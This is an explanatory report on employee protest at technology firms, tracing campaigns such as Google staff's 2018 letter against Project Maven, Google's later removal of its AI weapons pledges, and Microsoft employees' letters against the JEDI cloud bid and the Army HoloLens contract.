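# Employee protest at technology firms: what triggers it and whether it changes decisions

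## How technology workers protest, and what counts as an effect

Employee protest at technology firms is organised objection by staff to something their employer does. *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, a 2020 history by Ben Tarnoff, sorts it by subject: pay and working conditions, discrimination and harassment at work, and the harm that a company's products or contracts do to other people. Since 2018, concern about such harm has led staff at Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and other firms to campaign against contracts with armies and immigration agencies and over how companies govern artificial intelligence (AI).

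Employees often first protest a contract months or years after their company signed it, a delay called the lag. The trigger is the event after which a group of employees first acts together, though their grievance may be much older. One hypothesis is that the trigger tends to be a rival action, meaning a public decision by a competing firm, such as refusing or signing a similar contract. It is harder to tell whether protest then changes anything, because companies drop and amend contracts for many reasons and do not always disclose those reasons.

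### Before 2018

Around 1970, Computer People for Peace protested against the Vietnam War at conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025, *The Future of Tech Labor*). In the same period, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement campaigned against the camera company's business in apartheid South Africa. Two employees, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, had learned that the South African state used Polaroid's instant pictures in the passbooks it forced Black people to carry. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, calls the campaign the first anti-apartheid boycott of a US corporation. Polaroid ended its South African business in 1977, after the press reported that its distributor there was secretly supplying the government, so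 it is hard to say how much the protest contributed to that decision. Later cases are scattered. IBM employees organised over South Africa in 1979, and in 1986 fourteen AT&T employees signed a letter warning the US military about errors in the planned "Star Wars" missile defence.

The modern wave began with the US election of 2016. Donald Trump had said during the campaign that he would set up a database to track Muslims, and in December a group of technology workers published the Never Again pledge, whose signers refused to help identify people by race, religion or national origin. The name alluded to the punch-card machines that IBM had supplied to Nazi Germany. The pledge gathered 1,300 signatures in two days and 2,843 by the time the organisers closed it after eight days. It was vague about method, listing both whistleblowing and resignation, and Tarnoff thinks many of the newly active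 did not yet know what to do with their anger. By 2018 they had settled on pressing their employers over particular contracts.

Most counts of the rise in protest by tech workers come from one archive, *Collective Action in Tech* (Tan and Nedzhvetskaya, 2020), which JS Tan, a former tech worker, and Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya, a sociologist, helped to build. By March 2023 it held 506 actions, and *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action* (Anonymous and Chau) dates 477 of them to 2007 or later. The Guardian's *What we learned from over a decade of tech activism* (2019) reported more than 100 actions that year, almost triple the figure for 2018 and nine times the figure for 2017. The final count for 2019 was 114, and Progressive International's *2020* (2021) gives the archive's count for 2020 as 119. The total fell in 2021. In MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance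 of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022), Tan and Nedzhvetskaya attributed the fall to workers moving from open letters to union drives, which take longer.

The archive covers warehouse staff and delivery riders as well as engineers, and much of the 2020 total is Amazon workers protesting over Covid-19, in a year when white-collar actions fell. The compilers searched mainly English-language news, so a low count may only reflect less press coverage. They are also participants, since Collective Action in Tech describes itself as an organising project as well as a research one. These limitations can't explain a rise as large as the one from 2017 to 2019, but they could probably explain small differences between years.

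### What each form of protest costs

In collective dissent, a group of employees openly objects to a decision by their employer. Its forms differ most in what participants risk losing.

An internal petition is the least demanding form of protest. Someone posts a text on a company mailing list or message board, and colleagues add their names. Management can see who signed, but outsiders can't unless someone leaks it. An open letter is a published statement of demands that employees sign by name or anonymously. Customers and journalists can read it, and future employers can see who signed by name. The distinction blurs in practice because internal petitions leak. Abdalla searched US newspapers up to March 2025 and found 153 reported actions by workers at Google and Microsoft, of which 33 were anonymous leaks and another 33 were petitions and similar quiet internal protests.

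Letters and petitions are the most common form of protest on record. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) coded 150 separate actions from the archive's entries on ethical issues. Just under half (73) were letters or petitions, compared with 13 assemblies, 11 protest strikes and 9 unions or similar bodies. The archive's authors counted 31 open letters in 2020 but saw little evidence that companies consistently meet the demands in such letters.

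A walkout is a short stoppage, usually of a few hours. Participants are visibly absent from their desks, but a large walkout protects them because a firm cannot easily fire so many people. More than 20,000 Google employees and contractors in fifty cities walked out on November 1, 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. A sit-in is riskier because a small group occupies an office, and the company can call the police and easily identify and fire everyone inside. Google staff held sit-ins in 2024 to protest cloud contracts with the Israeli government.

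Forming a union to press a demand takes months of recruiting, often against an employer who has hired consultants to stop it. In the United States, a union normally has to win a majority vote overseen by the National Labor Relations Board before the company must bargain with it. Even then, the company must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but management still chooses the customers. The Alphabet Workers Union, at Google's parent company, is a minority union, meaning that staff can join and pay dues but the union can't negotiate an agreement for the whole workforce. Some staff still see unions as a way to influence products. Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* describes the union drive at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as an effort to gain more control over the technology.

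Employees who resign in protest give up their salary, their unvested shares and any further say inside the company. An engineer with savings and other job offers loses little, but a worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled foreign staff, depends on the job for the right to stay in the country.

That ordering is rough, and people who have taken part in protests would change parts of it. Abdalla asked current and recently departed Google and Microsoft activists to compare 37 kinds of action, four at a time, picking the most and least risky and the most and least effective. Actions seen as riskier also tended to be seen as more effective, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean identical orderings). Among protests, strikes and disruptive workplace protests ranked highest on both measures. Of eight families of action, quitting ranked second for risk, after violence, but in the lower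 half for impact. Quitting loudly was rated much more effective than quitting quietly and only slightly riskier. Only five people completed the whole exercise, and they were rating their impressions, so the result is better evidence of how activists choose tactics than of which tactics work.

The usual explanation for why a letter can influence a company is that employees have leverage, mostly because people who are hard to replace might leave. Tarnoff argues that software engineers are expensive to hire and train and can easily find other work, so management fears bad morale even when nobody stops working. A long list of signatures also provides an estimate of how many people might leave. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applies the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice (trying to change an organisation) and exit (leaving it). The paper attributes the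 early successes partly to the scarcity of AI specialists, who could then earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year with little experience.

This leverage depends on the job market and on how far employers will go to punish protesters. Sum and colleagues write that layoffs have reached engineers and retaliation has become more common. Nicholas Anway wrote on the labour-law site OnLabor in 2022 that the acting head of the labour board thought Google had "arguably violated" the law when it fired three employees who had campaigned against contracts with the US border agency.

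### When staff can find out, and when a company can still leave

Employees have few chances to protest a government contract in time to affect it. In the usual US procedure, an agency publishes a request for proposals and companies bid. If the work is unclassified, staff can read the request and guess that their employer will compete, though the bid itself is confidential. The company can withdraw easily at this point because it has promised nothing. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

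The Pentagon publishes notices of its larger contracts after awarding them, but a notice may be only a few lines long, with little about what the product will do. The award also makes it harder for the company to withdraw. Federal contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience but do not give the supplier the same right. A company that stops work risks a claim for default and a bad record in later bids. Abdalla adds that firms have begun to accept clauses that bar them from cancelling in response to pressure from workers.

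A company can reconsider a government contract when it comes up for renewal, but this may not be at the end of the first period. Many contracts add optional years, and the government usually decides whether to use them, at a price the company has already agreed to. The company is free to leave only when the options run out or the agreement expires. Google waited for the expiry date with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to drone footage. It announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, which let it leave without breaking the agreement.

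Employees have more trouble identifying government work when it is subcontracted. The agency deals with a lead contractor and the public notice names that firm, so employees of a supplier further down may not know that the government is the final customer. A cloud company can also supply a government indirectly, through the firms that rent its servers. In 2018 and 2019, Amazon employees objected to hosting Palantir, a data analysis company whose software US immigration authorities used, so the contract at issue was Palantir's rather than Amazon's.

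Classified work is the hardest to see, because only staff with security clearance know the details and the supplier may be unable to observe how the customer uses its product. But the preparations can be visible. Classified systems need an "air gap", a physical separation from other machines. Boag and colleagues describe how an influential group of Google engineers refused to build one in 2018. Without it, Google would have been at a serious disadvantage in competing with Amazon and Microsoft for defence contracts. The engineers were objecting to a whole category of future deals at the one stage where the company needed their labour.

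A company can also limit a contract without ending it. Most providers publish a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with the product, and a breach gives the company grounds to suspend service. In July 2019, Amazon employees who wanted Palantir off the company's servers argued that Palantir had violated the terms of service. A government customer may ask for different wording, especially "all lawful uses", which removes any limits the company sets beyond the law. Staff who object to that wording often ask for red lines, uses that the company will not support, mainly mass domestic surveillance and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Contract wording is rarely public, so employees may know for years that a deal exists without knowing what it permits.

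A company can withdraw from a contract most easily before the award, when employees know least about it. By the time they know enough to object, the company is usually bound. Google's management signed the Maven contract in September 2017 and tried to keep it quiet, and the letter against it began to circulate in February 2018. Secrecy alone may explain the five-month lag. A rival's action is more worth considering as an explanation for the timing of a protest when staff had long known about a contract and done nothing.

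### Grading an outcome

Outcomes fall into four grades. In a reversal, the company drops the contested deal. In a partial change, it keeps the deal but cuts the terms or scope. In a procedural change, it leaves the deal as it is but adds principles or a review process. The fourth grade is no change. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems that includes Maven, also sorts outcomes into levels.

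One campaign can have two kinds of effect. Google's decision not to renew Maven was a reversal, even though the company kept the contract until it expired, and the AI principles it published a week later were a procedural change. Boag and colleagues borrow a rule from the union organiser Jane McAlevey that workers need more power to win concessions that cost the employer more. A set of principles can cost a company almost no revenue, so procedural changes are likely to be common, and they are weak evidence of workers' power unless they later block a deal.

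To tell whether a protest affected a decision or just coincided with it, we need to know whether the decision followed the protest, whether the company or an insider gave the protest as a reason, and whether another reason was enough to explain the decision.

Checking whether a protest came before the company's decision rules out some famous events as examples of protest changing a decision. In January 2017, more than 2,000 Google employees walked out over Trump's ban on entry from seven mostly Muslim countries. They made no demands, the chief executive spoke at the rally, and Google had already joined a court case against the ban, so there was no company decision left for the walkout to change.

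There is better evidence that the Never Again pledge had an effect. Boag and colleagues report that before the pledge, Twitter was the only large technology firm to have publicly opposed a Muslim registry, and that Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others made similar commitments afterwards. They also note that the Trump administration never pursued the registry. This is much weaker evidence, because governments often abandon campaign promises and nobody in the administration is on record as attributing the outcome to a shortage of willing programmers.

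It is harder to tell whether employees influenced Amazon's decision to stop selling facial recognition to the police. About 500 of them signed a letter against the sales in June 2018, but Amazon did not change its policy for two years. In June 2020, after the police murder of George Floyd had brought tens of millions of people onto the streets, IBM said it would stop selling the technology. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium soon afterwards and extended it indefinitely in 2021. Either the street demonstrations or IBM's move could plausibly explain the moratorium without the letter. Boag and colleagues see the letter as one part of years of research and campaigning that had made suspension look like the safe choice by 2020. That may well be right, in which case the letter contributed to the decision but did not bring it about by itself.

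Companies and protest organisers both have reasons to misstate why a decision was made. Executives have a motive to cite something other than the protest, because admitting that they gave way invites more petitions and worries government customers. Organisers have a motive to credit the protest. Leaked emails and the accounts of managers who were in the room are better evidence than either side's press statements. Without such evidence, a protest that came shortly before a decision is only a possible cause of it.

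## Project Maven at Google, 2018

The effect of the campaign against Project Maven is easier to judge than most, because there are leaked emails and accounts from people who heard a manager explain her decision. The Department of Defense set up Maven in April 2017, starting with drone video because US drones were collecting more footage than analysts could watch. The software was meant to identify vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories, and it could track individual people as they came and went. Conger and Cameron made Google's involvement public on March 6, 2018, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, where they wrote that the military had reportedly been using the software against the Islamic State since December 2017.

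### A contract Google hoped to keep quiet

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 under an 18-month agreement. It worked through ECS Federal, the Virginia company that held the Pentagon contract, and this arrangement kept Google's name out of public view. The terms also barred press releases without mutual consent.

A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Employees who opposed the work called it a customised surveillance engine, and an internal timeline of the project fits their description better than Google's. In October 2017 a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would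 use the product. Google's engineers kept refining the product and its user interface with the military, and were considering how to handle "more challenging use-cases".

The timeline comes from The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), which also published emails about the contract's value. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million. But in September 2017 Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, had told colleagues that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Black also expected spending to reach $250 million a year ("expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year"). The Intercept took this to mean Google's revenue, but it could equally mean the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme, which was $221 million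 in the 2020 fiscal year. If so, Google could have expected only a share of it.

Black valued the contract for other reasons too. Google had won it after what she called a five-month race among the big AI companies, including Amazon. The Pentagon was now "really fast tracking" the security certification of Google's cloud, which she called "priceless". Amazon and Microsoft already sold cloud services that could hold secret data, but Google did not. She also said Maven was directly related to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently meaning JEDI.

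The people who sold the contract expected trouble if it became known. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, called it "red meat to the media" and worried about stories that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Black predicted that the news "will eventually get out", possibly through a freedom of information request, and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but Google never did.

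### From a mailing list to resignations

Tarnoff writes that some Google employees heard about the contract before the press did, raised concerns through official channels without success, and then turned to the company's internal forums. Google had thousands of mailing lists, an in-house social network and a meme board called Memegen, and its culture let employees openly challenge management on them. In the week before Conger and Cameron's article, someone shared details of Maven on one of the lists, and the discussion spread through the company. Some employees were outraged, while others thought the project raised wider ethical questions about machine learning.

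According to Tarnoff, the open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, dates from February 2018. That leaves only a few days between the mailing-list discussion and the letter, unless a smaller group had started earlier. Either way, the campaign began before the press coverage, though the coverage surely helped it grow.

Greene tried to reassure staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The organisers answered her in the letter, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed in full. They accepted that her assurances ruled out a narrow set of direct uses, but wrote that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those tasks. They demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare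 technology.

Much of the letter appeals to Google's own interests. The signers warned that Maven would damage the brand, the public's trust and Google's ability to compete for talent. They also addressed an argument against protesting, that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part in Maven too. They replied that this made the contract no less risky for Google, whose history, motto ("don't be evil") and reach set it apart.

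By April 4, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). Organisers also compiled research on Maven, spread memes about it and asked pointed questions at company meetings. Fortune (2018) reported that some employees left a town hall that month still worried that Google was pursuing the JEDI contract, which could involve combat operations. The article also cited a senior defence official who described Maven as a pathfinder for further Google work at the Pentagon.

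ICRAC, a network of researchers who campaign against autonomous weapons, published the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. The letter backed the employees' demand that Google end the contract and asked Google and its parent company, Alphabet, to commit not to develop military technologies. More than 700 academics had signed it by June.

In mid-May the press learned that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. One of them said in Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) that they could no longer in good faith recommend Google to anyone, and so had to ask why they were still there. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* says employees also left over Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference, a large gathering of the American right, and over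 concerns about diversity.

Reports of the protest's size vary a little. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) gave more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen resignations, while Firstpost reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported "dozens" of resignations, which looks too high beside the other reports. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in twenty signed.

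### The June announcements

The Intercept published the leaked emails on May 31. The next morning, at a weekly Google Cloud meeting known as the Weather Report, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Employees had asked for immediate cancellation, but Google would finish the remaining nine months of work. The Intercept (2018) noted that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

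Pichai published the company's AI Principles on June 7. They set out seven objectives for AI, for example that it should be socially beneficial and accountable to people, and then four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, though where there was a material risk of harm Google could still go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
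- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- anything built for a purpose that breaches generally recognised human rights or international law

Google added that it would go on working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

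The employees had demanded that Google stay out of "warfare technology" altogether, but the principles ruled out only weapons and closely related technologies. The principles might not even have excluded Maven. Google had always said that the software was for non-offensive uses and that people reviewed its output, so by the company's own description its main purpose was not to injure anyone. A critic could answer that finding targets directly facilitates injury, but Google would decide whether the principles applied. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how the company would be accountable for keeping to the principles. Google later formed internal review programmes, including a Responsible Innovation team, but these also answered to the company.

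### Why Google gave up the contract

The best evidence that protest caused the decision is what Greene told her own staff. Three people at the meeting told Gizmodo she said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces the passage. Several other outlets repeated this account, but their reports aren't independent confirmation. The New York Times had its own source, and its report, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018), presented the decision as an attempt to head off a rebellion. Greene had some reason to flatter unhappy employees, but she also had a strong reason not to tell them that petitions work, which makes her remark more credible.

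Greene gave two other explanations. She told staff that Google had always said this was an 18-month contract, implying that it was just expiring. This is hard to believe given the emails, in which her sales team looked forward to years of growth. She also said that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Its enthusiasm may have cooled, but her division was still seeking the far larger JEDI contract when she made the announcement.

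It is harder to tell whether Google was responding to its employees or to bad publicity. Li was worried about the press in September 2017, months before any known staff protest, and the emails that embarrassed the company came out the day before Greene spoke. Bad publicity alone might have been enough, but much of it came from employees, who talked to reporters and made news with their letter in April and their resignations in May. Without their campaign, there would have been a story about a drone contract in March and probably little after that. Tarnoff adds that the cancellation surprised the organisers, which suggests they had seen no sign that Google already planned to leave.

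The protest very probably changed Google's decision, but that decision cost the company little at the time. Google gave up no revenue under the current contract and an uncertain share of a growing programme. It was still in the bidding for JEDI, which it left that October, partly on the grounds that the work might conflict with its new principles. The shortage of AI specialists that Belfield stresses probably explains why a few thousand signatures worried management, but it must have helped that giving way cost so little.

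### What happened to Maven

The employees kept Google out of Maven but did not stop the military from getting the technology. The Pentagon put another $100 million into the programme a month after the news broke, and other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, the programme's main software, to $1.3 billion through 2029. US forces used that system to find and rank targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

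Google's exit was incomplete. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's cloud. The new contractor would use only basic computing, not Google's AI services, and Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Renting out servers is different from building a system to recognise objects in drone footage, but the letter had said that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties, and some signers would have seen the arrangement as doing that. In July, The Intercept (2019) reported that some Google workers were complaining that the company indirectly supported military AI through firms it backed.

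Google's withdrawal affected relations between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon more broadly. The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on internal documents and interviews with officials, reported that the Defense Department was "reeling" from the rejection and struggling to plan a response. Tarnoff writes that the Pentagon launched technology ethics initiatives to defuse dissent among engineers. Some distrust of Google remained at the Pentagon in 2026.

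### Google removes the pledges, 2025

Google kept its list of applications it would not pursue for less than seven years, deleting it on February 4, 2025. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) used a copy in the Internet Archive to show that all four items were still there on January 30. Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). That promise covers how Google does its work but doesn't rule out any kind of work in advance.

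Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) quotes the passage. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) put more weight on the timing, a few weeks after Pichai had attended Donald Trump's second inauguration. However, Belfield quotes Hassabis as having once told AI researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagreed with, because researchers were in short supply.

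Staff reacted quickly, though on a smaller scale than in 2018. The same day, Parul Koul, a software engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, criticised Google for making the change "without input from its employees or the broader public". Employees posted sarcastic and defiant memes on Memegen, some of them aimed at Pichai, HRKatha reported. A week later No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign of Google and Amazon workers against their companies' Israeli government contract, published *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025), which linked the removal to Google's decision the same week to cut back its diversity programmes. The group wrote that Fiona Cicconi, Google's head of personnel, had told staff the diversity cuts were meant to protect government contracts from "risk".

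On February 19, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Pichai with questions about the new policy, citing the concerns of current and former employees. In The Nation in April, Emma Jackson, who had worked at Google for more than twenty years and organised with the union and No Tech for Apartheid, urged colleagues to resist the "militarization of our work". The union objected again in December, when Google agreed to supply its Gemini models for a Pentagon AI service open to 3 million personnel.

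None of this came close to the thousands of signatures and the resignations of 2018, and Google did not restore the pledges. One reason may be that employees had no particular contract to ask the company to cancel. Another is that organising had become harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Beatrice Nolan, for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), that Google had since shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. Google had also made the pledges without a binding agreement with its staff, so it needed nobody's consent to delete them.

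### Dates and trigger

Google signed the contract in September 2017. Staff were discussing it widely by about the end of February 2018, and the first collective protest, the letter to Pichai, began circulating that month. Conger and Cameron's article appeared on March 6, and Greene announced the decision on June 1, about three months after the letter. The contract expired in March 2019.

Disclosure of the contract inside the company triggered the protest. Employees acted within weeks of learning about it, possibly within days, and no rival had publicly refused or left Maven before they did. Rival action therefore does not explain the timing, and secrecy accounts for nearly all of the five-month lag.

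## The JEDI cloud contract, 2018

When Google gave up Maven, it was still competing for a much larger military contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). Under JEDI, the Pentagon planned to rent cloud computing for the whole US military from a single company. The winner would store and process unclassified, secret and top-secret data, at headquarters and for troops in the field. The Pentagon announced the plan in September 2017 and asked for bids on July 26, 2018.

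The contract could run for ten years and cost up to $10 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD’s Cloud Strategy and the JEDI Cloud Procurement* (2019), the Pentagon guaranteed only two years and $1 million, expected to spend about $210 million in those two years, and could then extend the contract three times. Officials said JEDI would cover only about 16 percent of the department's cloud work. But software built for one company's cloud can be hard to move to another's, so the winner might be difficult to replace. Several competitors objected to a single award for this reason, and because they thought the requirements favoured Amazon, which already ran a classified cloud for the CIA.

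Employees were more concerned about what the military would do with the system. At an industry event in March 2018, John Gibson, the Pentagon's chief management officer, said the programme was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". A cloud supplier does not choose targets, but it may have little control over what its customer runs on its servers.

### October 8 to 12, 2018

On October 8, 2018, Google said it would not bid for the JEDI contract, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google pulls out of the race* (2018). In a statement included in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*, Google said it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its four-month-old AI Principles, and that parts of the contract were beyond its current government certifications. It added that it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon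 had split the contract between suppliers.

On Tuesday, Julia White, a vice president in charge of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, published a post titled *Enabling intelligent cloud and intelligent edge solutions for government*. Most of it was about products, but White also wrote that Microsoft would open data centres for secret data by the end of March 2019 and intended to handle top-secret data too. She never mentioned JEDI, but the trade publication Nextgov, in a story that OODA Loop (2018) excerpted, read the post as a public declaration that Microsoft would bid. Google had pulled out the day before. White was probably not responding to Google, because her post announced partnerships with several other firms, which take more than a day to arrange.

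IBM followed Oracle on Wednesday in filing a complaint about the plan to award the contract to a single company. Both complaints went to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that hears disputes over federal bids.

Bids closed on Friday, October 12. Hours later, an open letter from "Employees of Microsoft" appeared on the blogging site Medium. It ended with the words "Microsoft, don't bid on JEDI", but Microsoft had already submitted its bid. (The Congressional Research Service gives October 9 as the closing date, but Microsoft and the trade press agree on October 12.)

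### Google's two reasons

Google had an ethical and a practical reason for not bidding, and employees had influenced both. The AI Principles were a result of the Maven campaign. The missing certifications had something to do with the air gap that engineers had refused to build earlier in 2018. Amazon and Microsoft already held the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal security standard for cloud services, while Google held only "Moderate". Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) counted nine engineers. One source told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had agreed to postpone the feature, while another said the engineers had got its scope reduced. The air gap was not very difficult to build, though, and Bloomberg noted that Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. The refusal probably delayed Google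 and made it somewhat less confident that its own staff would support a bid.

Google could bid despite lacking certifications, because the winner would have six months after the award to qualify for secret data and nine months for top-secret data, according to Washington Technology's *Just in time for JEDI, Microsoft readies secret cloud* (2018). Google's managers also had reason to worry about their employees. In April, Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018) reported that company leaders had hidden their interest in JEDI even from employees. A senior defence official told the publication that Google's internal ambivalence was "baggage" that made the company a less attractive partner.

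However, Google had little chance of winning. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* described it as a long shot for Pentagon cloud work even before the protests. A company that expects to lose gives up little by dropping out, and may prefer to say that it did so on principle. The protests probably contributed to Google's decision, but the evidence is weaker than for Maven, where witnesses heard the responsible manager blame the backlash.

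### The letter from "Employees of Microsoft"

According to FedScoop's *‘Don’t bid on JEDI,’ employees tell Microsoft* (2018), the writers objected to helping the military wage war, saying they had joined Microsoft to empower people, "not with the intent of ending lives and enhancing lethality". They also complained that the contract was so large and secretive that workers could hardly tell what they would be building.

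The employees argued that Microsoft was breaking its own rules. The company had published *The Future Computed*, a book of ethical guidelines for AI, and the employees wanted its internal AI ethics committee to review JEDI, CRN's *Employees To Microsoft* reported. Nextgov's *Microsoft workers urge company to pass on JEDI* described them as seeking principles modelled on Google's. Google's principles listed uses that the company would refuse, and Google had just cited them when it declined a contract. Microsoft's principles were that AI should be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent and accountable. A military targeting system could arguably meet most of these. Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract* quotes the employees asking what Microsoft's principles meant for "the violent application of powerful A.I. technology".

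The Microsoft employees cited Google as evidence that workers could win, writing that its executives "were left with no choice but to pull out of the bid", and only after thousands of Google workers had spoken out. This was an exaggeration, because the thousands had signed a letter about Maven, not JEDI, and Google had also cited its certifications as a reason for withdrawing. The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract* repeated the mistake, describing the Google campaign as one against JEDI.

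They also anticipated the objection that another company would take the contract. They answered by asking workers at that company to refuse as well, and added that "A race to the bottom is not an ethical position". This doesn't show that refusing would have kept the technology from the military. Amazon was the favourite to win, and nothing in the letter suggested that its employees were about to stop it. But the argument is stronger as a claim that Microsoft's staff are responsible for their own work, whatever Amazon does.

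The letter's weakness was that it carried no names and no count of signatories, so nobody could tell how many people were behind it. FedScoop noted that it was the account's first post and that nothing in it proved a link to Microsoft. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company could not verify the letter but always encouraged employees to share their views. Medium later confirmed to The Hill that Microsoft employees had written it, so the authorship is fairly certain, but management still could not estimate from it how many staff might leave. The letter also came too late for its one request, though the writers may have raised the matter internally first.

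### What set the letter off

Microsoft's interest in JEDI became public in March, when the company took part in an industry event about the contract on March 7. Defense One reported in April that Microsoft was contacting the media about its bid. Microsoft employees organised that summer against a contract with US immigration authorities, but there is no record of a collective protest against the JEDI bid until October 12, four days after Google left and three days after White's post.

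The writers cited White's post as proof that Microsoft was pursuing the contract, so it was probably the immediate trigger for the letter. But they could have learned most of what was in it back in the spring. Google's exit gave them new evidence that a major competitor could withdraw days before the deadline and give an ethical reason, and the letter relied heavily on that example. The deadline is a less convincing trigger, since a group working towards it would presumably have published before it passed.

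Both events probably set off the letter. White's post gave the writers something to object to. They could have written a letter without Google's exit, but the exit gave them more reason to believe that Microsoft might withdraw. This is better evidence than Maven that a rival's action can trigger protest, though the two events came a day apart, which makes their effects hard to separate. The case can't show why protest begins long after a company signs a contract, because the employees acted a year before anyone signed this one.

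### Microsoft's reply

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Brad Smith, its president, discussed military work at a staff Q&A on October 25. Smith published their position the next day in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). Without mentioning the letter, he wrote that Microsoft had worked with the Defense Department for four decades, had "readily decided this summer" to pursue JEDI and would keep supplying the armed forces.

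Smith mainly argued that companies have more influence over the ethics of military technology if they take part. He wrote that governments would be less likely to handle autonomous weapons wisely if the people who know most about AI withdrew. He added that civilian authorities control the US military, and promised that Microsoft would press for laws on the responsible use of AI. His argument may be right about public debate, but it left the limits on military use to the government. Smith did not name any use that Microsoft itself would refuse or say whether the ethics committee would review JEDI.

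He also offered employees who objected to a project help in moving to other work. This would help an engineer assigned to a team building something for the Army, but it does much less for someone who works on Azure in general, because the military would use many of the same services as other customers. The letter's writers had already said that the average employee would be unable to know whether their code was meant to harm people. Microsoft did not withdraw its bid or change its policy.

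### The HoloLens letter, February 2019

The dispute soon moved to a contract that Microsoft had already signed. In November 2018, the Army agreed to pay up to $479 million for a military version of HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented-reality headset, which overlays digital images on the wearer's view. The Army wanted soldiers to use it in combat as well as in training.

On February 22, 2019, Microsoft Workers 4 Good published a letter to Nadella and Smith. More than fifty employees signed it at first, and others joined over the following days. They asked Microsoft to cancel its HoloLens contract with the Army, stop developing weapons technology, publish a policy on acceptable uses and appoint an independent ethics board. They also rejected Smith's offer of transfers. They wrote that engineers had worked on HoloLens before the contract existed, believing it would help people such as architects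 and surgeons, and had never had the chance to move because nobody told them it might become a weapon.

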